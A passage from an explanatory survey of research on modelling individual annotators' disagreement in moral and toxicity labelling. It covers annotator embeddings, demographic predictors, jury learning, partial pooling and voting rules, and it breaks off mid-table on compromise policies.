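Another is habit. Some people mark a moral concern at the slightest hint, while others wait for an explicit statement. Ren and colleagues tested how far such tendencies could explain the bias-only results. They calculated how often each annotator used each label, relative to everyone else. Someone who marked care in 30 percent of tweets, when the overall rate was 20 percent, would get a ratio of 1.5. When they replaced the learned biases with these ratios, the model did about as well.

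They argue that the learned biases still capture something more, because the two sets of numbers differed considerably in size. This argument is weak, since whatever they added did not noticeably improve the predictions. The test applies only to the bias-only variant, which accounts for about four of the ten points. The other six come from the linear variant, which can respond to what a tweet is about.

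A frequency table can also reflect moral outlook. An annotator may notice purity more often because they care strongly about it or because they read its definition broadly. Training can leave both explanations possible. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which describes a related dataset, reports that 27 undergraduates trained for two months and were told to aim for consistency without ignoring their own beliefs. The researchers then chose five of them to label most of the corpus, partly because they agreed well with the others. This probably excluded some careless annotators and may also have excluded some who saw moral questions differently.

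Third, the model may have learned about topics instead of people. Annotators of the Twitter corpus worked on different parts of it, and some groups of annotators had few or no tweets in common. If someone labelled mainly tweets about Hurricane Sandy, their layer in the linear variant may have specialised in how people write about a hurricane. That would improve predictions of their labels even if every other annotator would have labelled the same tweets identically. It would also help explain why the layers did badly when the researchers used them on the whole corpus. A model with one layer per topic, instead of one per annotator, would show how much of the gain comes from this, but Ren and colleagues did not include one among the three models they compared.

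Some of the differences seem to come from the annotators themselves. Ren and colleagues looked at four people who had labelled similar tweets. Two of them tended to avoid moral labels on both care and fairness, which looks like general caution. The other two leaned towards harm and away from care, but on fairness one favoured "absent" and the other favoured moral labels. General caution can't explain that pattern, which could come from their values or from how they understood the definitions. The corpus's creators had collected information about the annotators' politics and moral values, which might have helped decide between these explanations, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to it.

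*Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) uses a more recent dataset that avoids the problem of topics. Its 24 annotators labelled the same 2,000 Reddit posts as moral or non-moral and completed psychological questionnaires. Any differences between their labels must come from the annotators, although some will still be slips.

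### Modelling hundreds of annotators

Large datasets often have hundreds of annotators who each label a few dozen items. Training a separate head for each annotator takes a lot of compute and, judging by the emotion data, is unreliable. An alternative is to describe each annotator with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use one output layer for everyone.

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach. Two of the researchers, Mokhberian and Hopp, had earlier improved classifiers by filtering out disagreement as noise, but this time they kept it. Their model adds the annotator's embedding to the text's and passes the sum to the output layer. Training also draws together the embeddings of people who give the same text the same label, and penalises large embeddings so that they don't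 overfit to a few answers.

The researchers calculated F1 for each annotator and averaged the results, so annotators who labeled few items counted as much as those who labeled many. None of the three tasks strictly involved moral judgment.

| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Trained on majority votes | Separate heads | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
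| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |

Using a separate head for each annotator did worse than ignoring which annotator gave each label. Annotator embeddings did best, but by only one to three points, and on irony and toxicity the differences were within the variation between training runs.

This model has the same limitation as the bias-only variant. The output layer, as Mokhberian and colleagues describe it, multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights, $W$. If $e_i$ is the text's embedding and $f_j$ is the annotator's, then

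$$W(e_i + f_j) + b = (We_i + b) + Wf_j$$

The first part is the same for every annotator and the second is the same for every text, so the embedding only makes one fixed adjustment per answer. For a yes-or-no question, this is a single threshold, such as how harsh a tweet must be before this person calls it offensive. The threshold is useful, but it can't describe someone who is offended by different things than other annotators are.

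Other models let the annotator's numbers interact with the text's, so they can represent an annotator as strict about one subject and lenient about another. Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe embedding models in this more general form in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works. They consider embeddings better suited than heads to datasets with thousands of annotators and few labels from each. But a model needs more labels to learn how someone responds to different subjects than to learn a single threshold, so the annotators with the fewest labels may benefit least from the flexibility.

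### Does demographic information help?

If a model has few or no labels from an annotator, it might use the person's age, gender, race and education instead. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total, all from the United States. The annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Some of these tasks are related to moral judgment, but none tests it directly.

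The researchers trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on four versions of the data. One contained only the text. The other three began with a line giving the annotator's demographic details, identification number, or both. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times because the differences in results could be small.

Demographic details somewhat improved the model's predictions of how annotators it had seen in training would rate new texts. Identification numbers, which let the model learn from each person's own ratings, improved the predictions much more. Adding demographic details to the identification numbers made no substantial difference.

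Even the smaller improvement from demographic details apparently came from the model learning how individual annotators rate texts, rather than how demographic groups do. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data with annotators whose combination was common. The improvement was large for the first group, but the second showed no consistent benefit. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does.

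The results for new annotators support this explanation. When the researchers tested the model on people who were not in the training data, adding demographic details to the text barely improved its predictions. Davani and colleagues did find that people from the same region or with similar moral values agreed slightly more with one another about offensive comments, but a small difference between group averages is of little use for predicting the judgments of any particular member.

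Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographic details predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. They also cite research on sexism in which annotators' attitudes mattered more than their demographics. For moral questions, asking people about their values might therefore work better than asking their age, but these experiments did not test that.

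### Adding a new annotator

The alternative is to ask the new person for some labels. Golazizian and colleagues developed a two-stage method for this and tested it on their moral Reddit posts. They first train a model with a separate head for each of a few annotators who have labelled everything. For each new annotator, they then train this model further on a small sample of that person's labels. The model learns what moral language generally looks like in the first stage, so in the second it only has to learn how the new person differs.

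In their main results, six of the 24 annotators labelled all the posts and the other 18 supplied 128 labels each. With the best-performing language model, this approach scored about 2 percent higher on F1 than a model with separate heads trained on everybody's labels. The researchers describe it as using 25 percent of the annotation budget, but that figure counts only the 12,000 labels from the first six annotators. The other 18 added 2,304, which brings the total to about 30 percent of the full 48,000, still a considerable saving.

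The researchers also compared ways of choosing the sample. One was to pick equal numbers of posts that the new annotator would call moral and non-moral, which in practice would require knowing the answers in advance. But choosing at random also beat the comparison model on the moral posts when the researchers used RoBERTa. The method worked less well with the larger Llama 3, which they found harder to adapt to individuals from a small sample.

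A small sample of an annotator's labels shows how often they call posts moral more reliably than it shows their views on particular topics. On average, annotators called 64 percent of these posts moral. Estimating such a rate for one annotator from a random sample of 16 labels gives a standard error of 12 percentage points, which falls to about four with 128 labels. But if an annotator disagrees with the others only on posts about religion, and one post in 20 is about religion, a random sample of 128 would contain six or seven such posts, and a sample of 16 would probably contain one or none.

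If a model has no labels from an annotator, it can only predict the average judgment of the annotators it was trained on. If it has a few labels, some methods pull its estimates for that annotator towards the group's. The group's judgment is a reasonable guess only for someone who usually agrees with others.

### Why dissenters are harder to predict

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) examined whether annotator models generally do worse for people who disagree with others. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. Most datasets cover hate speech, emotion, humour, politeness and similar subjects, but two come from *Social Chemistry 101* and cover social and moral norms. The algorithms included models with separate heads, methods based on recommendation systems, and a few simple averages for comparison.

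For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people gave the same text a different label. They then tested whether this score was related to the algorithms' errors, comparing annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm. They measured error by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual rating and dividing by the square of the scale's range. For yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no labels, this is the share of labels the algorithm gets wrong.

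Error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a yes-or-no task, that would mean two or three extra mistakes per hundred predictions. A model would make about five more mistakes per hundred for someone one standard deviation above the average in disagreement than for someone one below it. Leaving out any one family of algorithms did not remove the pattern. These models therefore predict dissenters worst, although representing dissenters is one of the main reasons for building annotator models.

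Because of their design, the models are likely to predict annotators who usually agree with the majority more accurately than those who often disagree. Suppose one annotator agrees with the majority on 90 percent of items and another on 60 percent. A model that always predicts the majority answer is right about the first annotator 90 percent of the time, but about the second only 60 percent. To do better on the second, a model has to learn from that person's own labels when to depart from the majority, because other people's labels help much less.

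Some people with high disagreement scores may also answer inconsistently rather than hold steady dissenting views. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. If a person's repeated answers to yes-or-no questions differ that often, even a model that always predicts their more frequent answer will be right only 75 to 85 percent of the time, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across items. Some of the higher error that Lowmanstone and colleagues found may therefore be impossible to remove.

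How much an annotator had labelled made no significant difference. The estimated effect of labelling less was 0.001 per standard deviation (p = 0.158). This seems to conflict with the evidence that separate heads fail when labels are scarce, but the estimate is an average over many kinds of algorithm, some of which work better with small samples. Every annotator also had at least one label in the training data, so the study did not test completely new people.

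The average could also hide a difference between annotators. A model may need few labels from someone who usually agrees with others, because the others' labels already predict theirs, but many more from a dissenter. Lowmanstone and colleagues estimated a single effect of labelling less across all annotators, so their result doesn't show whether extra labels would help the people whom the models predict worst.

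Annotator models can still have a smaller accuracy gap between dissenters and other annotators than majority-trained models do. Mokhberian and colleagues compared the quarter of annotators who least often agreed with the majority to everyone else. On their measure, where zero means no gap, the gap on offensive tweets was 0.14 for the majority-trained model and 0.07 for the model with embeddings. The gap fell from 0.20 to 0.05 on toxic tweets, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 on irony.

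## How does jury learning decide whose judgments count?

An annotator model predicts how each person would judge an item, but a platform still has to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. If it counts every prediction equally, the largest group in the dataset will usually determine the outcome, as in a majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that whoever deploys a classifier should instead choose whose judgments count by filling the seats of a simulated jury. The method was tested only on judging whether comments are toxic, which is related to moral judgment but distinct from it.

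### From twelve seats to a verdict

Suppose the owner of an online forum wants to know whether a comment is toxic. Jury learning works as follows:

1. The owner fills twelve seats. Each seat can go to a particular annotator from the dataset or to a description, such as "conservative" or "Black woman".
2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment.
3. The program draws annotators at random to fit the descriptions, and repeats the draw until it has 100 juries.
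4. It averages the predicted ratings on each jury. If the answers are yes or no instead of ratings, it takes a majority vote.
5. It returns the verdict of the median jury, the one in the middle when the juries are lined up by their averages, along with the share of juries that reached each verdict.

Using the median limits the damage if the model is badly wrong about a few jurors, but not if it is wrong about most of them in the same way.

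The share of juries that reach a verdict is easy to mistake for the share of people who agree with it. In an example of the program's output, eight of twelve jurors vote "toxic", and 85 percent of sampled juries reach that verdict. The 85 percent measures how much the verdict depends on which jurors are drawn. If two thirds of the eligible annotators would call a comment toxic, about 82 percent of random twelve-person juries will have a majority for "toxic" and another 11 percent will tie. A fairly divided group can therefore look almost unanimous. To make the division visible, the interface also shows how each juror voted and where that juror falls among others who fit the same description.

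### How the model predicts each juror

Gordon and colleagues adapted their model from the systems that recommend films. Such a system can usually see how other viewers rated a film, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the model has to work from the text. It combines three embeddings:

- The content embedding represents the comment. It comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, and lets the model apply what it learned from similar comments.
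- The group embeddings represent an annotator's recorded characteristics, such as gender, race and political affiliation. Everyone who shares a characteristic shares its embedding, so the model can pool the ratings of people who each labelled only a few comments.
- The annotator embedding represents how one person differs from others in the same groups.

The network then lets these features interact. It can learn, for instance, that one annotator tolerates swearing but objects to jokes about religion.

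The training data came from 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). There were 17,280 annotators in total, who rated about 31 comments each on average. If ratings of 1 or more count as "toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 35.9 percent of the time.

### Changing the jury

The jury can vary with the comment, which Gordon and colleagues call a conditional jury. In one example, six seats stay the same for every comment and the other six depend on its topic. Those six go to women if the comment mentions #MeToo and to Black jurors if it mentions Black Lives Matter. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which group each topic concerns, and that decision can be controversial too. For a comment about abortion, the seats might go to women, to religious believers or to both.

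The program can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats that group $k$ has now and $p_k^*$ is the number it would have afterwards, the program minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2$$

while keeping twelve jurors and moving their average rating across the threshold of 1. The invented numbers below show how this works for a comment that the current jury finds non-toxic.

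| | Predicted rating | Seats now | Seats after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| Group B | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Group C | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Jury's average rating | | 0.87 | 1.01 |

Giving group C one seat from each of the other groups changes the verdict to "toxic". The size of this change is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Taking both seats from group A instead would also reverse the verdict, but the size would be 4 + 4 = 8, so the program selects the first change.

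A forum owner who learns that changing two seats would reverse a decision has good reason to send the comment to a human moderator. However, when the seats belong to groups, the calculation uses a single predicted rating for each group, so it ignores the disagreement within groups that drawing 100 different juries is supposed to reveal.

### Results on toxic comments

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 new comments with 24,545 individual ratings. They measured the average distance between the predicted rating and the one each annotator gave.

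| Model | Average error per annotator |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment | 0.90 |
| Jury model with group information only | 0.81 |
| Jury model with group and individual information | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The full model's error also differed less between groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for White annotators, while the full model's errors were 0.65 and 0.60.

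The researchers also tested how well the model predicts the verdict of a whole jury. No comment had twelve ratings, but 550 had ten, so they treated each comment's ten annotators as a jury. The model missed the jury's average rating by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Part of this advantage came from the model being given information about which ten people had rated the comment, which the standard classifier lacked.

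In a separate study, 18 content moderators, 17 of whom worked on the chat platform Discord, each designed a jury for an imaginary social network, choosing jurors by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, leaving out two whose designers had used "other" to mean "anyone". In the original dataset, 74 percent of the annotators of an average comment were White. The share of non-White jurors on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, or about nine seats in twelve, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

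The moderators' juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on about 14 percent of comments. Two annotators picked at random disagreed about these comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the rest.

The make-up of the juries may not explain all of these reversals. The researchers compared the juries with a standard classifier, which predicts individual ratings less accurately, rather than with a jury that matched the dataset's own proportions. Some decisions might have changed regardless of who sat on the jury. The study also can't show that the new decisions were better, because that depends on whose judgment ought to count.

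### Asking the group that a comment targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue instead that when a statement may demean a group, the group's members are usually well placed to judge it, because it affects them most and they tend to have relevant experience. Their program therefore picks the judges itself. One language model identifies the group or groups a comment targets, and a second predicts how annotators from those groups would rate it.

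Another study used the same ratings as Gordon and colleagues, with one model to identify the groups a comment targets and a second to predict how annotators would rate it. The second model uses a short plain-English description of each annotator, which covers characteristics such as age, race and politics, and answers to survey questions about online content. Its predictions of the average rating from target-group members were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. Identifying the targeted groups was harder. On 100 hand-labelled comments, the first model named exactly the right groups 58 percent of the time and was at least partly right 81 percent of the time.

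These descriptions predicted individual ratings better without identification numbers (an average error of 0.69) than with them (0.74). This result conflicts with the findings of Orlikowski and colleagues, but the conflict may be only apparent. More than 91 percent of the distinct descriptions in this dataset fitted only one annotator, and a language model handles such a description more easily than a number. The jury model, whose design suits identification numbers, had an average error of 0.61 on the same data.

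Fleisig and colleagues also criticise hand-picked juries. The person choosing may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may favour jurors likely to confirm their own view. The researchers' program avoids this by applying one rule to every comment, but the rule is itself a moral choice, and they acknowledge that it is harder to apply when a comment accuses one group of hurting another. Many moral questions have no target group. If a woman considers breaking a promise to her dying father to help her brother, the people affected are her father and brother, and no demographic category can represent them.

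### Who chooses the jurors?

Jury learning gives a good deal of moral authority to the person who chooses the jurors. That person might leave out a group that matters, by accident or on purpose. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

Gordon and colleagues reply that a standard classifier already has a jury of sorts, made up of whoever happened to label the data. They would rather have someone choose it openly. They also want organisations to publish their juries and let people try out alternatives, so that those affected can object, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the improper removal of a juror. The first point is a good argument against treating the standard classifier as neutral. The second is less reassuring, because companies can publish a jury and then ignore the complaints. Gordon and colleagues themselves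 warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame.

A lottery would at least stop practitioners from picking the individuals. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers. Quotas on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, made the panel resemble the adult population of the United States. The researchers then trained one language model on the panel's preferences and another on everyone's.

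The comparison between the two models used 75 principles for AI behaviour from a public process in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, ranked the panel-trained model's answers higher 62 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but the result depends on an automated judge and a single draw of the panel. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the American part of the original study, so the panel matched US demographics even though most of its members lived elsewhere. Someone also had to choose the quotas, which Sana and colleagues call imperfect proxies for values.

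### Do demographic seats stereotype people?

Reserving a seat for "a Black juror" could suggest that Black people share one opinion. Gordon and colleagues reply that their model predicts individuals and fills the seat with a different member of the group each time it draws a jury. Their results support that design, since group information alone reduced the average error by 0.09 and individual information reduced it by another 0.20. But the smaller gain from group information also weakens the case for using demographics to choose jurors. If race and gender are fairly weak predictors of how someone will rate a comment, as other research also suggests, a demographically varied jury may not contain varied opinions.

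Another reason to reserve seats for a group is that its members bear the harm. People may deserve a say in decisions that affect them even if nobody can predict their ratings from their group membership. This argument seems strongest for comments that attack a group, and weaker for family quarrels or broken promises.

Jury learning can assign seats by any annotator characteristic that the dataset records, not only demographics. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, the most useful single fact about an annotator was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, slightly ahead of race. For moral dilemmas, a practitioner might reserve seats for people who care most about loyalty, fairness or preventing harm. Researchers would first have to ask annotators about those views, which raises privacy problems.

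### Jurors who never agreed to serve

The annotators represented in a simulated jury once rated a few dozen comments. They did not necessarily agree to have a model vote for them on thousands more, and they can't correct it when it gets them wrong. Gordon and colleagues treat this mainly as an issue of privacy and accuracy. They want researchers to warn future annotators that personal details, such as sexual orientation, might leak, and they recommend involving the people represented in checking the models. These steps would help, but warning annotators about leaks doesn't give researchers permission to simulate their votes.

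Fleisig and colleagues recommend using a model more modestly, to flag comments on which a community probably disagrees with the majority. The platform could then ask members of that community. This seems wiser than letting the model decide alone, especially since annotator models are least accurate at predicting the judgments of people who often dissent.

Simulated jurors also never discuss the case. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two things from real juries, a group that votes and a process for selecting it. They point out that discussion can polarise a group as well as help it. Still, in an experiment reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, participants were more likely to change their moral verdict when they learned that a larger share of people disagreed with them, and when those people were more certain. Some may have conformed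 without finding a better reason. Either way, if a model is trained only on ratings that people gave alone, its training data provide no evidence about what they would decide together.

### Is the verdict just another vote?

Jury learning combines the jurors' answers by majority vote or average, so a minority on the jury can lose just as it would have among the original annotators. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls "jury pluralism" a poor name because many people contribute, but the output may not represent the range of their opinions. Gordon and colleagues argue that many systems have to make one decision, and that their method lets people choose which majority makes it. Someone who wants a small group's view to prevail can give it seven of the twelve seats, but dissent from the other five then has no effect.

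Other rules can protect the losing side better. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, extend the jury idea to language models and describe a family of ways to combine jurors' scores. If $u_i$ is juror $i$'s score for an answer and there are $n$ jurors, the combined score is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

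When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. (At exactly 1, the formula needs a substitute, the geometric mean.)

Suppose three jurors score one chatbot answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all score another 0.6. The first answer has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.60. The second wins if only the lowest score counts, 0.6 to 0.1. Using the lowest score protects the unhappy juror but gives each juror a near-veto. Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rules can let the majority tyrannise everyone else and that averages can give fanatics too much influence. Comparing answers by their average or lowest score also assumes that one juror's 0.6 means the same as another's.

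A related approach gives some groups more weight when deciding whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, suitable weights can secure each group a minimum average benefit, though someone still has to set each group's minimum.

### Later tests on chatbots and moral questions

Most later work has studied toxicity or closely related judgments. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the jury model with a newer language model and tested how well it predicted individual ratings on five datasets. The tasks included judging the harm in chatbot conversations, the politeness of emails and how well doctors communicate with patients.

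The jury model was often second best, but it did much worse on the collection of toxic comments that Gordon and colleagues had used, possibly because only 40 percent of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. The overlap was at least 85 percent on the other tasks. Without it, the model had no earlier ratings from the person it was predicting. Xu and colleagues did not test moral reasoning, and say it remains to be seen whether their method would work for it.

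Some recent projects use the word "jury" differently. The "LLM jury" in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) is a panel of three language models from different companies that scored other models' medical answers. The panel did not represent any group of people. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors with assigned profiles and judged controversial criminal cases without deliberating as a group. Ideology and affinity influenced their verdicts, as legal psychologists have found with human jurors. But the profiles were invented, so there were no real annotators whose answers could show whether a prediction was right.

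The closest test on moral questions also used invented people. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) had juries of 30 choose among ten chatbot answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The jurors came from simulated populations of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman set each population's mix of moral priorities, giving more weight to authority and purity in the sixteenth century and to care and equality in the twenty-first. The results can therefore show how the method behaves, but not what people in any century believed.

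Freedman combined the jurors' rankings using four voting rules. Plurality and instant runoff rely on jurors' first choices, although instant runoff transfers votes as it eliminates the least popular answers. The other two rules use full rankings. Borda count awards points for each position, and Copeland's method selects the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries equally, they did so on only one of the three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, the rules based on first choices most often selected the sixteenth-century jury's favourite answer, while the rules based on full rankings most often selected the twentieth-century jury's favourite. This is probably because the sixteenth-century jurors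 agreed closely with one another, which concentrated their first choices on one answer, while more of the other jurors could accept the twentieth-century answer as a compromise. The mix of jurors was the same, so the choice of voting rule determined which century's view usually won.

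## When do cancelling error and preserving pluralism conflict?

Jury learning changes who sits on the panel, but it still averages the jurors' ratings or counts their votes. Averaging cancels sincere differences of view in the same way as careless answers. How much of each disappears depends on whether a researcher averages over different people or over one person's repeated answers.

### Four parts of a moral rating

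Suppose annotators rate how wrong an action is on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating that annotator $j$ gives item $i$ on occasion $t$ has four parts:

$$y_{ijt} = m_i + a_j + v_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $m_i$ is the item's average rating across all annotators, $a_j$ is the annotator's general tendency to rate harshly or leniently, $v_{ij}$ is their particular view of this item, and $e_{ijt}$ is occasion noise. If the item is about reading a partner's private messages, the average might be 60. One annotator is strict about most things, which adds 10, but thinks a strong suspicion of cheating excuses this act, which subtracts 30. Today they skim the text and miss a detail, which adds 5. They answer 45, and only the 5 points from the missed detail are a mistake.

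Chew and colleagues include the same parts, plus a term for how hard the item is to judge, in the version of their model that lets each annotator have their own true label. Psychologists divide up other matters of opinion in much the same way. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* separates what listeners generally agree on from each listener's particular tastes. It treats a listener's overall tendency to rate high or low as ambiguous, because someone who gives high ratings may find most voices attractive or may just favour the top of the scale. A moral annotator's harsh ratings are ambiguous in the same way.

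*Warm, lively, rough?*, a paper on impressions of artworks, uses a method that requires people to rate every work twice, because separating the last two parts takes repeated ratings.

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for general leanings, 15 for particular views and 15 for occasion noise. Variances (squared standard deviations) show what averaging does to each part.

| | Variance from leaning | Variance from particular view | Variance from noise |
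|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 | 225 | 225 |
| Average of nine people, one answer each | 11 | 25 | 25 |
| Average of one person's nine answers | 100 | 225 | 25 |

Averaging over people shrinks all three parts of the disagreement at the same rate. This is ideal for estimating an item's average, but a panel large enough to remove the noise also removes the differences between people's views. Averaging one person's repeated answers to the same item removes only the noise.

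The calculation assumes that annotators' leanings and views are independent. A leaning that the whole panel shares does not cancel at all.

### A firm 60/40 split

The same thing happens with votes. Suppose 60 percent of a population always call an action wrong, 40 percent always call it acceptable, and nobody ever mislabels it by accident. Researchers draw a panel at random and record the majority's answer.

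| Size of panel | Larger camp wins | Smaller camp wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Suppose researchers label 1,000 actions on which people split 60 to 40, using the majority vote of a panel for each. With panels of three, about 350 gold labels will match the minority's view. With panels of 101, about 20 will. Condorcet's theorem gives the same percentages for judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, but here there is no error to remove, so a bigger panel only makes the minority's view less likely to appear in the labels. The small panels don't really represent the minority either, since chance determines which 350 actions get its label, and anyone who later uses the dataset will probably take those labels for errors.

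Asking the same people again improves the result only when their answers are noisy. If three people from the two firm camps each answer nine times, the larger camp wins 65 percent of the time, the same as if each had answered once. If instead everyone wavers, saying "wrong" 60 percent of the time, the majority of those 27 answers will be "wrong" 86 percent of the time.

### Mixing a person's answers with the group's

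A researcher who wants to keep individual views without keeping every slip can use partial pooling, which mixes a person's own answers with the group's. The mixed-effects models that Chew and colleagues recommend work on this principle. For one annotator and one item, the estimate is

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = w\,\bar{y}_{ij} + (1-w)\,g_{ij}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2/r}$$

Here $\bar{y}_{ij}$ is the average of the person's $r$ answers, and $g_{ij}$ is the rating we would predict for the person from the group's answers, which is the item's average plus the person's general leaning. The variance of particular views is $\sigma_v^2$, and the variance of noise is $\sigma_e^2$. If the two variances are equal, the weight on the person's own answers is 0.5 after one answer and 0.8 after four.

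Consider a lone dissenter. The group's answers predict a rating of 70, but her settled view is 30.

| Times she has answered | Weight on her own answers | Estimate of her view, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 38 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 34 |

After one answer, the estimate places the annotator exactly in the middle of the scale, a position she has never held. After four answers, the estimate drops to 38, which is still eight points closer to the group than she is.

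Partial pooling still works well for most annotators. With the standard deviations above and one answer per annotator, it reduces the typical error in estimating an annotator's view from 15 points to about 11, but for the dissenter it raises the error from 15 to 21. If particular views follow a normal distribution, partial pooling gives a better estimate than the person's own single answer for about 92 percent of annotators and a worse one for the 8 percent with the most unusual views of that item.

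The weight also depends on how much other people's views differ. If people mostly share a view, so that the variance of noise is four times that of particular views, the dissenter's own answer gets a weight of only 0.2, and she would have to answer 16 times to raise it to 0.8. The rule is sensible because most of the unusual answers in such a population are slips, but it makes the rare sincere dissenter's view especially hard to detect. A majority vote would still be worse for her, because it would ignore her view no matter how many times she answered.

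### When the two aims agree

Removing error loses little real disagreement when most dissent consists of slips. Boerstler and colleagues found this for easy choices between kidney patients, where people who gave a minority answer seldom repeated it.

Averaging is also harmless when the answers reflect a shared view, as with one person's repeated answers or those of a group whose members agree about the item. Jiang, Ustun and Hullman, in *Learning from Personal Preferences*, accept majority voting where each item has a single true answer. For subjective tasks, they propose a set of models, each specialised for a different segment of the population. Noise can then cancel within each segment without merging the views of different segments. The benefit depends on drawing the boundaries well, because someone who disagrees with the rest of their segment is again a lone dissenter.

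Chew and colleagues offer a test of whether annotators disagree because some items are hard or because the annotators belong to different camps. Annotators judge whether one another's labels make sense, and a model estimates how much their approval depends on the item, who wrote the label, who is judging it, and the pairing of those two people. If items account for nearly all the variation, some items are hard for everyone, and combining answers is reasonable. If the same pairs keep approving each other's labels, the annotators probably belong to camps.

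This test might give a different result for moral items than for plain factual reading. Chew and colleagues also modelled departures from the consensus label in the language-inference data that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected. The variance was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds of labelling. With four annotators reading short passages, there was little room for lasting differences of outlook.

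### When they conflict

The two aims conflict when researchers have few answers from each person. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines labels that separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones, a task related to moral judgment. Each post had three annotators, and the researchers acknowledge that a two-to-one split could mean that one annotator has a different threshold for hate or misread the post. Discarding the minority answers therefore removes some real differences in view along with some errors, while keeping them retains both.

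The two goals also conflict when dissent follows a pattern. A majority vote tends to cancel random mistakes because they are scattered across items and people, but it also removes a group's consistent dissent from every item on which the group is outnumbered. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) expresses the safety labels of different demographic groups as sets of rules. Most groups had rules that picked out content they considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority's. That protects groups who want more caution, but not a minority who think the majority is too strict, because the added rules can only mark content as less safe.

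The conflict is sharpest when someone has to take a single action. Even if a dataset stores both camps' answers, a forum moderator still has to delete a comment or keep it. If a compromise is available, the rule for combining views matters a great deal. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among three health policies that benefited three equal groups by different amounts. In one scenario, the benefit was a cheaper medical visit.

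| | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

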